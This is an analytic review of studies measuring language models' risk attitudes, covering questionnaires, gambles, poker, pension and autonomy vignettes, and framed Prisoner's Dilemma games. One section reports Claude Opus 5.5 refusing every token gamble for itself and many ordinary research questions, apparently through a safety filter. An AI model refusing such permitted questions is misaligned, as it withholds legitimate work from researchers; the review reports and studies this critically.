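Zeng and colleagues gave 12 models 50 DOSPERT items, ten for each domain, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to do each activity. Scores range from 20, for the lowest rating on every item, to 100, for the highest. The published scores average about 70 for recreation, 66 for social risks, 55 for finance, 33 for health and 22 for ethics. Every model scored higher for recreation than for health.

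That shared pattern doesn't show that the models are more cautious about health than about recreation when the risks are the same, because DOSPERT's items aren't matched. The answers are also only stated preferences about activities that a language model can't do.

The models ranked similarly in some pairs of domains but not in others. Across the 12 models, the published finance scores correlate 0.83 with the health scores but only 0.06 with the social scores. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was the second boldest model in finance but the second most cautious in social matters. With only 12 models, one or two unusual ones can change these correlations considerably. Among people, Weber and colleagues found almost no correlation between risk-taking in investing and in health.

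Zeng and colleagues also repeated the questionnaire five times with six of the models. Total scores changed little. GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed between 54.8 and 55.6, and the most variable model, LLaMA 3.2-3b, stayed between 58 and 64. This shows stability only in the total score on one questionnaire. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Five ways to measure one attitude

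Ouyang and colleagues tested far more models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, but changed mainly the way they asked about risk. They put five questions to each model 100 times:

- Are you risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving?
- How willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 10?
- How much of $10 would you bet, with a 67 percent chance of losing the bet and a 33 percent chance of winning 2.5 times as much?
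- Which of six gambles would you choose, from a sure 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70?
- How much would you put in a stock market fund instead of Treasury bonds, from 0 to 10?

The first two questions are about risk in general and the other three are about money. The paper concludes that each model has a "remarkably stable" risk persona, but its averages for individual models show much less agreement, as in these four examples.

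| Model | Calls itself risk-averse | Willingness to take risks (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Gamble chosen (1 = safest, 6 = riskiest) | Stock market fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-Lion 7B | 0% | 7.00 | $6.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 5.30 | $9.56 | 2.71 | 6.87 |
| Gemma 7B | 89% | 5.93 | $3.16 | 6.00 | 4.52 |
| RakutenAI 7B | 0% | 7.00 | $1.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |

Sea-Lion takes fairly large risks in every task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bets nearly everything in the third task but chooses fairly safe gambles in the fourth. Gemma usually answers that it is risk-averse, yet it always picks the riskiest gamble, which has the same average payoff as the next riskiest but a wider spread. It may just have picked the last option listed, since the paper mentions shuffling the options only for the first question.

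Across all 50 models, the correlation between published averages is about 0.31 for the bet and the fund, 0.22 for the gambles and the fund, and close to zero for the bet and the gambles. Frey and colleagues also found weak agreement between tasks in people. Two testers who each used a different one of these methods to measure caution would often rank the models quite differently.

The paper itself tests consistency differently, by checking whether a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour. It did to some extent. A model that always called itself risk-averse put about 1.6 points less in the fund, on a scale of 0 to 10, than one that always called itself risk-neutral. In each of the other four tasks, including the 0–10 rating, at least one of the two self-descriptions (risk-averse or risk-loving) predicted the answers in the expected direction, but usually only one did.

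The order of the models was more stable when only the stakes changed. Their ranks in the fund task at the original stakes explained 73 percent of the variation in ranks when the stakes were ten times as high, and 95 percent when they were 100 times as high. For the other two money tasks, the figures ranged from 45 to 64 percent. The questions differed only in the amounts, so a model that repeated its usual answer would have kept its rank.

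### The effect of alignment training

*Alignment training* is further training that makes a model behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with a crime. Ouyang and colleagues found that models with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious, but the safety ranking explained only about 9 percent of the variation in risk rankings.

They then trained five models on 178 example conversations that rewarded harmless, helpful and honest answers, keeping a quarter of the examples for validation. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which began with the fewest ethical constraints, changed the most. Its accuracy on test questions about harmlessness rose from 56 to 100 percent. The table compares the original model with versions trained on one quality or on all three.

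| Mistral version | Willingness (0–10) | Bet out of $10 | Gamble (1–6) | Fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 7.02 | $4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 6.03 | $3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 |
| All three | 4.05 | $1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 |

Training on all three qualities made Mistral more cautious on every measure. Training on only one had mixed results, and the version trained to be helpful took more risk on two of the four measures. Across the five models, a 10-percentage-point rise in the ethics score was associated with a drop in risk-taking of 2 to 8 percent of the scale, depending on the task. That estimate rests on only five changes in the ethics score, no matter how many times each model answered. GPT-4o's score barely changed because it already scored above 90 percent on all three qualities.

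Ouyang and colleagues also told the models to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The version of Mistral trained on all three qualities bet nothing and chose the second-safest gamble under every instruction. The researchers interpret this as caution that prompts can't easily override. But a model following the risk-averse instruction should have chosen the safest gamble, so this one may have become less responsive to the question rather than more averse to risk. Its accuracy on a sentiment test also fell from 70 to 17 percent, so the training affected more than its ethics.

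The main comparison is between each trained model and the same model before training. It shows that the training changed the models' answers, but it can't separate the effect of the ethical content from the effect of retraining on a small set of short conversations. Adding a version trained on the same number of unrelated examples would help separate the two effects.

A further experiment went beyond simple money questions by having the Mistral models read earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors, and predict whether each firm would raise or cut its capital spending. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original model's forecasts averaged 0.124, compared with 0.001 for the version trained on all three qualities. The researchers describe the lower forecasts as excessive caution. However, "no change" and "no information is provided" both counted as 0, so an average near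 zero could also come from a model that rarely gave a forecast.

### Poker with different opponents and stakes

The poker study complements one-off questions by measuring risk-taking through repeated actions. Rong and colleagues had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their chips. They recorded how often each model voluntarily put chips in before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised the bet at that stage. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, and another 30 against the other five models.

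When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent of hands and raised in about 21 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18 to 23 percent and raised in 6 to 15 percent. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions. At mixed tables, four models showed no significant change in either measure, while GPT-5.4 became more active and Gemini became less active. The models' styles of play therefore persisted when their opponents changed, but this comparison covers only one game.

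But differences in playing style don't necessarily reflect differences in risk attitude, because two players with the same attitude will enter different numbers of hands if one judges its cards or opponents better. At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31 percent of all hands and Gemini won 8 percent, so some of GPT-5.4's apparent boldness may have been good judgement. The published averages for chips won cover only winning hands, so they don't show which style was more profitable overall.

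The researchers then raised the *big blind*, a forced bet that each player makes in turn, across four levels from 10 to 200 chips, while every player still started with 1,000. The share of hands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by about 4.8 percentage points on average with each increase. GPT-5.4 cut back more on raising than on entering, and Gemini barely changed. In a separate test, the researchers cut one model's starting chips to 500 or 100. Most models entered fewer hands, but Gemini again played much as before. Rong and colleagues point out that a model can look stable because it ignores risks that should matter.

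Entering fewer hands is also an ambiguous sign of caution when the forced bets are large. At a table of six with a big blind of 200, a player who folds every hand loses, on average, a fifth of the starting stack every six hands from that bet alone, compared with 1 percent when the big blind is 10. Higher blinds increase the chips lost by folding as well as the chips needed to play, so a model that folds more often as the blinds rise may be running a greater risk of losing all its chips.

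## A test battery that separates the numbers from the story

A stable ranking of models could reflect the "personalities" in risk-taking that *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* describes, or just how closely each model follows expected value. To tell which, a tester has to know how each model chooses when a gamble is given only as numbers, and how much adding a story changes those choices. Mikaelson and colleagues, at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measured both. They found that several leading models choose almost the same way with a story as with the numbers alone, and they argue that this is why newer models look more consistent.

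The paper is a preprint, and its text doesn't match its tables in a few places, so some of its claims need checking against the data.

### The baseline and the 21 conditions

The nine models are Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. They all answered ladders of questions like Dana's. Every gamble has even odds of a low and a high payoff, so the results can't show how the models treat a small chance of a disaster or a jackpot.

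The numeric baseline came from 16 bare gambles with expected values from $4 to $200. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed close to the expected value on all of them. GLM-5.2 was far more cautious and would have swapped an even chance of $400 or nothing for a sure payment of about $65. Qwen3-8B has no baseline because it took every sure amount on the ladder for the gambles with the widest spread.

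The models then faced 21 conditions that add some context to the gamble.

| Conditions | Number | Example of a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, for the model itself, another AI or a person | 8 | 20 tokens or none |
| Vignettes about an AI system: processing speed, user ratings, energy, training data, tools, autonomy, number of users | 7 | 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review |
| Vignettes about human affairs: medicine, investing, farming, transport, schools, conservation | 6 | A pension fund's return of 12 or 2 percent a year |

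In six of the token conditions, the model chooses for itself or for another AI. The tokens either have no stated use, give the recipient extra GPU cores (processing power), or set the strength of *steering*, an adjustment that would make the recipient's later responses more helpful and aligned. In the other two conditions, the model chooses for a person, and the tokens either have no stated use or are worth $10 each.

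The payoffs differ in size and unit across the vignettes, so the choices are not matched. Comparing each vignette with the baseline removes the effect of the numbers, but a vignette also gives the model a role and much more text to read, so a shift in its choices may not come from the domain.

The token ladder moves in whole tokens, so a certainty equivalent (CE) of 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. A risk-neutral model prefers the gamble of 20 tokens or none to a sure 9, and a sure 11 to the gamble. At a sure 10, the two options are worth the same on average. The ladder puts the model's CE at 9.5 if it takes the sure option there and at 10.5 if it gambles. This half-step weakens the paper's claim that every model except Qwen3-8B is at least somewhat risk-averse. GPT-5.6 Sol's baseline is about 0.475 on the normalised scale, where 0.5 is neutral, and a risk-neutral model that breaks ties towards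 the sure option would get the same score on a ladder of 20 steps.

### Which models are stable

The researchers measured stability with the token gamble on four models, one of which, Grok 4.6, is not among the nine. The first column below shows the standard deviation of the CE across repeated runs. The other columns show the largest difference in CE that each kind of change produced. The columns for rewording and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the versions. All figures are in tokens.

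| Model | Repeated runs | Rewording | Added sentence | Option order | Questions together or apart | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models by every measure. The paper's text calls it "substantially more stable than the other models", which contradicts its data. The effects are nontrivial, since on the scale of Dana's $100 gamble, a shift of 1.46 tokens would be about $7 and the shift from option order would be nearly $5. Option order is no reason to choose differently, so sensitivity to relevant details can't explain all of the instability.

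In a separate comparison of OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, instability scores mostly fell with each generation and were lower in larger models. The full-size models also moved towards risk neutrality, with their average CE rising from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Showing the older models all the sure amounts in one conversation, or prompting them to reason, brought them closer to the expected value. Both methods make it easier to calculate the gamble's average and compare it with the sure amount, which first suggested to the researchers that the growing stability might come from calculation.

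### Stakes and recipients

The stakes experiment is a good test of whether a model maximises expected value, because the prompt states the gamble's expected value. Each gamble pays half or one and a half times its expected value, which rises from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all grew more cautious as the stakes rose. Sonnet 5's risk premium fell from about −10 to −24 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from zero to about −8 percent. At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 was indifferent between a sure $7.6 million and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

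That caution may be sensible, since most people would get much more use from their first $5 million than from their third. But it shows that the nearly flat baselines, which stop at $200, don't describe these models at every scale. The format of the question also strongly affected Qwen3-8B's choices. It stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality at every stake when the prompt included the expected value, although it had taken every sure amount on the widest bare gambles.

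Five of the nine models also chose differently depending on the recipient. The table shows their CEs in tokens when the tokens have no stated use.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

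All five were most cautious when deciding for a person. Opus 5 was more careful with its own tokens than with another AI's, while Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick were less careful with their own. The other four models stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 throughout.

When giving the tokens a use shifted a model's choices, it usually made the model more cautious. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. Most shifts were small, and only two exceeded one token, both in Claude Opus 5 when the tokens controlled steering. Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted reliably only when the tokens were money for a person, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no reliable shift.

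Statistically reliable shifts can still be small on the scale the researchers use to compare domains. All eight of Opus 5's token conditions lie within 0.04 of its numeric baseline, which is $4 on Dana's ladder.

### Which stories moved the models

Only one of the 21 conditions, the pension-fund vignette, moved GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Pro off their baselines, and it made all three more cautious. The paper is inconsistent about Claude Sonnet 5. Its main results report no shift in any condition, but its comparison of model generations lists Sonnet 5 among the models that the pension vignette moved.

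A model that counts as unmoved may still have shifted a little. GPT-5.6 Sol switches so abruptly that a story would have to move its CE by about one token, or $5 on Dana's ladder, for the shift to count under the researchers' half-step rule.

Claude Opus 5 shifted on nine of the thirteen vignettes, always towards caution. Its average shift over all 21 conditions was −0.094, but it shifted by −0.44 on the vignette about autonomy and by −0.31 on the one about its number of users. In the autonomy vignette, an AI system can accept a fixed share of decisions to make without human review, or gamble on a framework that allows either 80 or 10 in every 100. In one reply, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 in every 100 over the gamble, which averages 45. It explained that oversight catches its errors and that a framework described as possibly containing errors was a bad one to work under. When Gemini 3.8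 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were offered a guaranteed 34, they compared it with the average of 45 and gambled.

The largest shift in the study may therefore have little to do with risk. A model that sees no benefit in more autonomy has nothing to gain from the gamble, even if it readily takes risks with money. The medical vignette has a different problem. In it, a policymaker must choose between a treatment that gives patients 8.5 more years on average and one that gives half of them 15 years and the other half 2. Across thousands of patients, the total number of years gained is almost certain under either treatment, so the choice is largely about inequality between patients.

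Llama 4 Maverick moved in the opposite direction from Opus 5. It was cautious on bare dollar gambles but bolder than that baseline predicted in all 21 conditions, which brought it close to risk neutrality. The researchers read its explanations and concluded that it assumes an attitude to risk when a question doesn't say who is deciding or why, details that a story supplies. For this model, the bare numbers were the unusual case, so a numeric baseline doesn't necessarily show a model's "natural" attitude to risk.

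No model was clearly risk-averse in some conditions and clearly risk-seeking in others. The students in Weber and colleagues' study rarely showed this pattern either.

### Whether the pension fund is a different decision

In the pension vignette, a manager of teachers' retirement savings chooses between two funds for the next ten years. Harbour Index has a sure return, which varies along the ladder. Meridian Growth has an even chance of returning 12 percent or 2 percent a year. A model that averages those two figures should be indifferent between the funds when Harbour Index returns 7 percent a year.

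Compounding changes that answer. After ten years, each dollar in Meridian becomes $3.11 or $1.22, an average of $2.16, which is what a sure return of 8 percent a year would produce. Compounding also widens the gap between the good and bad outcomes, which makes a strongly risk-averse chooser more cautious. The table shows the sure return that is as good as Meridian for choosers with different values of r, the measure of risk aversion under power utility.

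| Risk aversion | If the money stays in for one year | For ten years |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (risk-neutral) | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| r = 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| r = 5 | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| r = 10 | 5.9% | 2.8% |

Two of Opus 5's replies show how easily this goes wrong. Both compared Meridian with a sure 5 percent. In one, the model chose the sure return and correctly noted that it is better at an r of about 5. In the other, it chose Meridian and claimed that the gamble is worth 5.9 percent a year even at an r of 10. That is the figure for one year, but the correct figure over ten years is 2.8 percent. So at least one of the model's risk-neutral choices rested on a mistake.

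The manager's duty adds consequences that the bare gamble doesn't have. Pensions are fixed promises, so a shortfall can mean cuts or higher contributions, while a surplus does much less for the teachers. Several replies include this reasoning. Under the definition of structure used here, these consequences make the vignette a different decision, so a shift toward caution is not inconsistent.

But duty doesn't always mean choosing the sure return. If the fund needs 7 percent a year to pay its pensions, a sure 5 percent will leave it short, while Meridian has an even chance of earning enough. Gemini 3.8 Flash made this argument in one reply and chose Meridian, but in another it preferred a sure 5 percent to protect the teachers. The vignette never gives the fund's required return, so the model can assume a different one in each reply.

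The size of the fund could also explain the shift. The researchers' formula uses the numbers in a story whatever their unit, so it uses choices between bare gambles worth about $7 to predict the choice between returns averaging 7 percent. A real teachers' pension fund could hold billions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both became more cautious as dollar stakes rose, so the one story that changed their choices may have done so because it implied very large sums. A version about one teacher's $100 account would help separate the effect of the stakes from that of the investment setting.

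### Older and newer models

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the same battery on an older model from each of seven of the families. The older models were more cautious overall. GPT-4o had an average normalised CE of 0.17, which means it would prefer a sure $20 to Dana's $100 gamble. Stories changed the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable conditions and their successors' choices in 43 of 141. The researchers present this as a gain in consistency.

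That total hides two opposite trends. The first four rows below use the paper's counts, and the last row is the totals minus those counts.

| Family | Conditions that moved the older model | Conditions that moved the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet (4 and 5) | 11 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT (4o and 5.6) | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini (2.5 Pro and 3.8 Flash) | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and V4 Pro) | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, Kimi and GLM together | 26 | 39 or 40 |

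In four families, nearly all the effects of the stories disappeared, but in the other three they became more common. For Llama and GLM, the researchers explain that the newer models had become more cautious on bare gambles, while the stories still brought them close to risk neutrality. That explanation is fair, but it means these models' choices now depend more on whether there is a story. The comparison leaves out Claude Opus 5, the most cautious and changeable of the leading models, because the study includes no older counterpart for it.

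### Whether one calculation explains the consistency

The researchers suggest that newer models increasingly solve a risky choice by calculating each option's expected value and picking the larger number. This would explain why their choices are stable when the question is reworded and consistent when it moves from a hospital to a farm, since the calculation gives the same answer each time. A model that chose this way would not have a risk attitude.

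To test this, they examined 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value and 6,311 in which it chose the higher one. Two other language models coded what each reply said, without knowing which model had written it. A third settled most of their disagreements.

Wrong calculations explained at most 5 percent of any model's departures from expected value, except among the GLM models, where the figure reached 11 percent. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of the replies that departed from it. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 gave the story priority over the numbers more often than their successors did. Among the replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the story rose in all seven families, with the largest rise from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

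These figures show that the newer models write less about the story, but the models don't necessarily disregard it. A model could consider the story, decide that it doesn't matter, and leave it out of a short reply. The researchers used two models to classify whether replies that discussed the story had deliberately set it aside, but the two hardly agreed, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's written reasons may differ from whatever produced its choice.

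Even in the pension vignette, some models did more than take a simple average. In 74 replies, a model used the story in its calculations and worked out something suited to investing, such as the fund's average value after ten years. Most of these replies came from newer models.

#### Two results that don't fit

The growing caution at high stakes counts against the simple form of the explanation, because a model that always maximised expected value would have a risk premium of zero at both $10 and $10 million. Four of the most capable models didn't, although they had the expected value available, while the two smaller models stayed close to expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't show that these models generally maximise expected value.

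Some risk-averse choices were also very stable. The researchers wrote three scenarios in which a low outcome triggers a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the seizure of a bank. Models were cautious in these scenarios, yet rewording them moved the normalised CE by only 0.01 to 0.06. In three comparison scenarios, where a low outcome only meant less of something, rewording moved the CE by 0.15 to 0.24.

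A threshold makes a rule other than maximising expected value attractive. Suppose a bridge closes if its safety score falls below 30, and the choice is between a sure score of 40 and an even chance of 0 or 100. A model whose rule is to keep the bridge open will take the sure 40 however the question is worded, and will do the same for any sure score of 30 or more. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model is stable when the scenario lets it settle on one rule, even if that rule doesn't maximise expected value. Without a threshold, a model has to decide each time whether to maximise the quantity or be cautious with it.

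This revised explanation fits the results better, but it rests on three purpose-written scenarios of each kind. If it is right, we can also infer less about a model's risk attitudes from its stability. A model that follows "maximise the average" in one domain and "never cross the threshold" in another would be perfectly stable within each domain but could still be very inconsistent between them.

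Independent evidence supports the role of calculation. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that they fell into two groups. Reasoning models tended to choose rationally, and their choices changed little with the order of the options or with whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational and more sensitive to both. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference. If so, part of the apparent trend between generations may come from this training, which newer models are more likely to have had.

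### A study that seems to show the reverse

In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that models' preferences become more human-like as models advance. They gave twelve models sixteen classic questions from research on human biases and collected 100 answers to each. Six questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to gambles and delays, and the other ten concern beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample.

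Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, the trend was instead toward correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve beliefs, though they didn't test either idea.

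The two studies cover different periods. The most advanced models in the NBER paper are from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, is one of the older models in the Rethink Priorities comparison. Preferences could have become more human-like up to about 2024 and closer to expected value after that.

They also define a rational choice differently. In one NBER question, a person who has received $1,000 chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more or nothing. In the second version, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made these same choices every time.

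Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the sure option in both versions. But all four options leave the person with $1,500 on average, so a model that maximised expected value would have no reason to prefer any of them. If it happened to gamble both times, they would classify its answer as neither rational nor human-like. A model could therefore get closer to maximising expected value without scoring as more rational.

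The studies agree that the older models' departures did not come from ignorance of the method. Bini and colleagues gave models a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, but it did not reduce the biases in three questions about gambles. A summary of known human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share by 4.3 points across all six preference questions. These questions are famous, though, so the models may have learned people's usual answers to them. That is less likely for a gamble over tokens.

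### Refusals in Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every time when choosing tokens for itself, even if the tokens had no stated use, and 69 percent of the time when choosing them for a person. It refused 70 percent of questions in the vignettes about AI and 33 percent in those about human affairs. Even among the bare gambles, it refused a third of the time for one combination of average and spread. Claude Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5 none of 18,150.

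Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option did. The decision was the same in both cases, so the wording must have triggered most of these refusals. The researchers attribute them to a safety filter that returns a refusal code without a reason. The paper describes this as more extreme risk aversion, but refusals from such a filter may not reflect how the model weighs risks at all.

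Dropping the refusals and scoring the remaining answers wouldn't solve the problem. Even with equal numbers of questions in each order, nine out of ten usable answers about autonomy would come from the version that lists the sure option first, so any preference for the option listed first would look like caution.

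## Same rules, different story: games and investigation tasks

Several newer models seem to choose between gambles by calculating expected value, whatever the story. Decisions that involve another player or many steps offer no equally simple calculation. The best choice may depend on what the other player does, and an investigator has to decide where to look before knowing where the answer is. The story can influence these choices more, and experiments of this kind have produced some of the largest effects of a story on language models.

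### One game under two names

In a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the first language-model experiment below, both players receive 5 points if they both cooperate and 3 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 10 and the other 2. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does (10 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 2), but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

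In 2004, Liberman, Samuels and Ross published two experiments with such a game, one with American college students and the other with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Participants played several rounds of it as either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". According to Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024), people cooperated far less under the Wall Street name, and most of them ended up with fewer points. Others had tried to predict the players' choices from their reputations, but they failed to tell the cooperators from the defectors and greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

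Players can have a good reason to respond to a game's name when the game has several rounds. A player who expects a partner to return cooperation can earn more by cooperating early, and the name "Community Game" may raise that expectation in both players. This reason doesn't apply to single-round games, which most of the experiments on language models use.

### Executives and friends

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested whether a story has a similar effect on models. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Each model played four games. The table shows the points a player receives in each.

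| Game | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect | Best for your own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 | Always defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | Do the opposite of the other player |
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Do the same as the other player |
| Prisoner's Delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Always cooperate |

The researchers put each game into five stories: a summit between two countries, a meeting between two chief executives, talks between industry leaders on environmental policy, a choice of projects by colleagues who want promotion, and a decision between two friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations of game and story 300 times per model, for a total of 18,000 decisions across all models. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first.

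The original article shows its cooperation rates only in charts. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later used those charts to estimate the rates for two of the stories, without running any models. The table gives their estimates, with the business rate first and the friendship rate second.

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
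| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

GPT-4 never cooperated in the business version of the Prisoner's Dilemma but cooperated 98.7 percent of the time in the friendship version. That gives a robustness score of about 0.05, where 1 means identical behaviour in both stories. The average scores over the four games, without the 30 percent shrinkage in the published figures, are about 0.95 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for LLaMa-2 and 0.50 for GPT-4.

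GPT-3.5 played worst despite having the best score. In the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, it defected most of the time in both stories. Lorè and Heydari describe GPT-3.5 as highly sensitive to context because the story influenced its choices more than the game did, though neither had much influence. On their measure of importance, the friendship story scored 0.016 for GPT-3.5 and about ten times as much, 0.161, for GPT-4, which they describe as more focused on the game.

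#### Whether friendship justifies the switch

A player who cares only about its own points has no reason to cooperate with a friend in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, however trustworthy the friend is. In Snowdrift, trust gives such a player a reason to defect. If the friend cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3 + 2*q* points on average and defecting earns 2 + 8*q*, so defecting is better whenever *q* is above 1/6. GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 instead moved strongly toward cooperating with friends. The Stag Hunt is the only game here in which greater trust in a friend can turn cooperating from the worse choice into the better one for a selfish player.

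Generosity alone doesn't easily explain cooperating with a friend. Suppose a player values each of the friend's points at *w* of its own. If the friend cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is worth 5 + 5*w* and defecting is worth 10 + 2*w*, so cooperating is better only if *w* is above 5/3. A player who valued both players' points equally would prefer that exactly one of them defected, because the total would be 12 points instead of 10. A strong dislike of unequal results would justify cooperating, and GPT-4's explanation of its choice was close to this. The explanation was that 5 points each was the best mutual outcome and that the friendship mattered beyond this one interaction.

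The stories also set different goals. The chief executive's "ultimate goal" is to make the largest profit for the firm. The friend's goal is to choose whatever most benefits the friendship and fits the friend's personal values, and points are a subjective score of how well a choice does that. The same numbers therefore measure different things, and a model that cooperates for the sake of the friendship is partly following instructions, although both versions then tell the model to get as many points as it can. A cleaner test would use the same goal in every story and change only the relationship.

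The switch isn't necessarily harmful either. Two copies of GPT-4 playing each other at these rates would earn 3 points each as executives and about 5 as friends.

### Later framing studies

Lorè and Heydari used one story for each setting, so a few words in the friendship story might account for its effect. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a Llama model write 100 stories for each of 60 combinations of topic, relationship and real or imaginary world. All 6,000 were meant to describe a Prisoner's Dilemma. Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o then chose twice in each one, with the labels A and B swapped the second time.

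The topic made a large difference. Llama cooperated in 75 percent of stories about 21st-century global politics but only 26 percent of those about sport. As expected, GPT-4o cooperated more with allies (72 percent of the time) than with enemies (44 percent). Whether the world was real or imaginary made almost no difference on average, but a large one for some combinations of topic and relationship. Between allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 98 percent in the real world to 37 percent in an imaginary one.

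These stories are not closely matched, because Robinson and Burden told the story-writing model to leave out the payoffs. In their published example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank can each offer loans on strict or flexible terms. If both choose strict terms, they achieve moderate success and a sense of accomplishment. If only one switches to flexible terms, it gains a short-term advantage. A reader could reasonably prefer the moderate success, and the game would then be a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating can be the better choice. Some of the variation between topics may therefore come from differences in the games. But the models often labeled the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their choices varied just as much in those cases, which suggests that misreading the game isn't the whole explanation.

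Swapping the labels changed 15 percent of Llama's and Claude's decisions and 21 percent of GPT-4o's. The models usually cooperated less when cooperating was option B. They could have been responding to the letter or to its position, since A was listed first both times. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) separated the two by listing B first in its own games, where the models still favored A.

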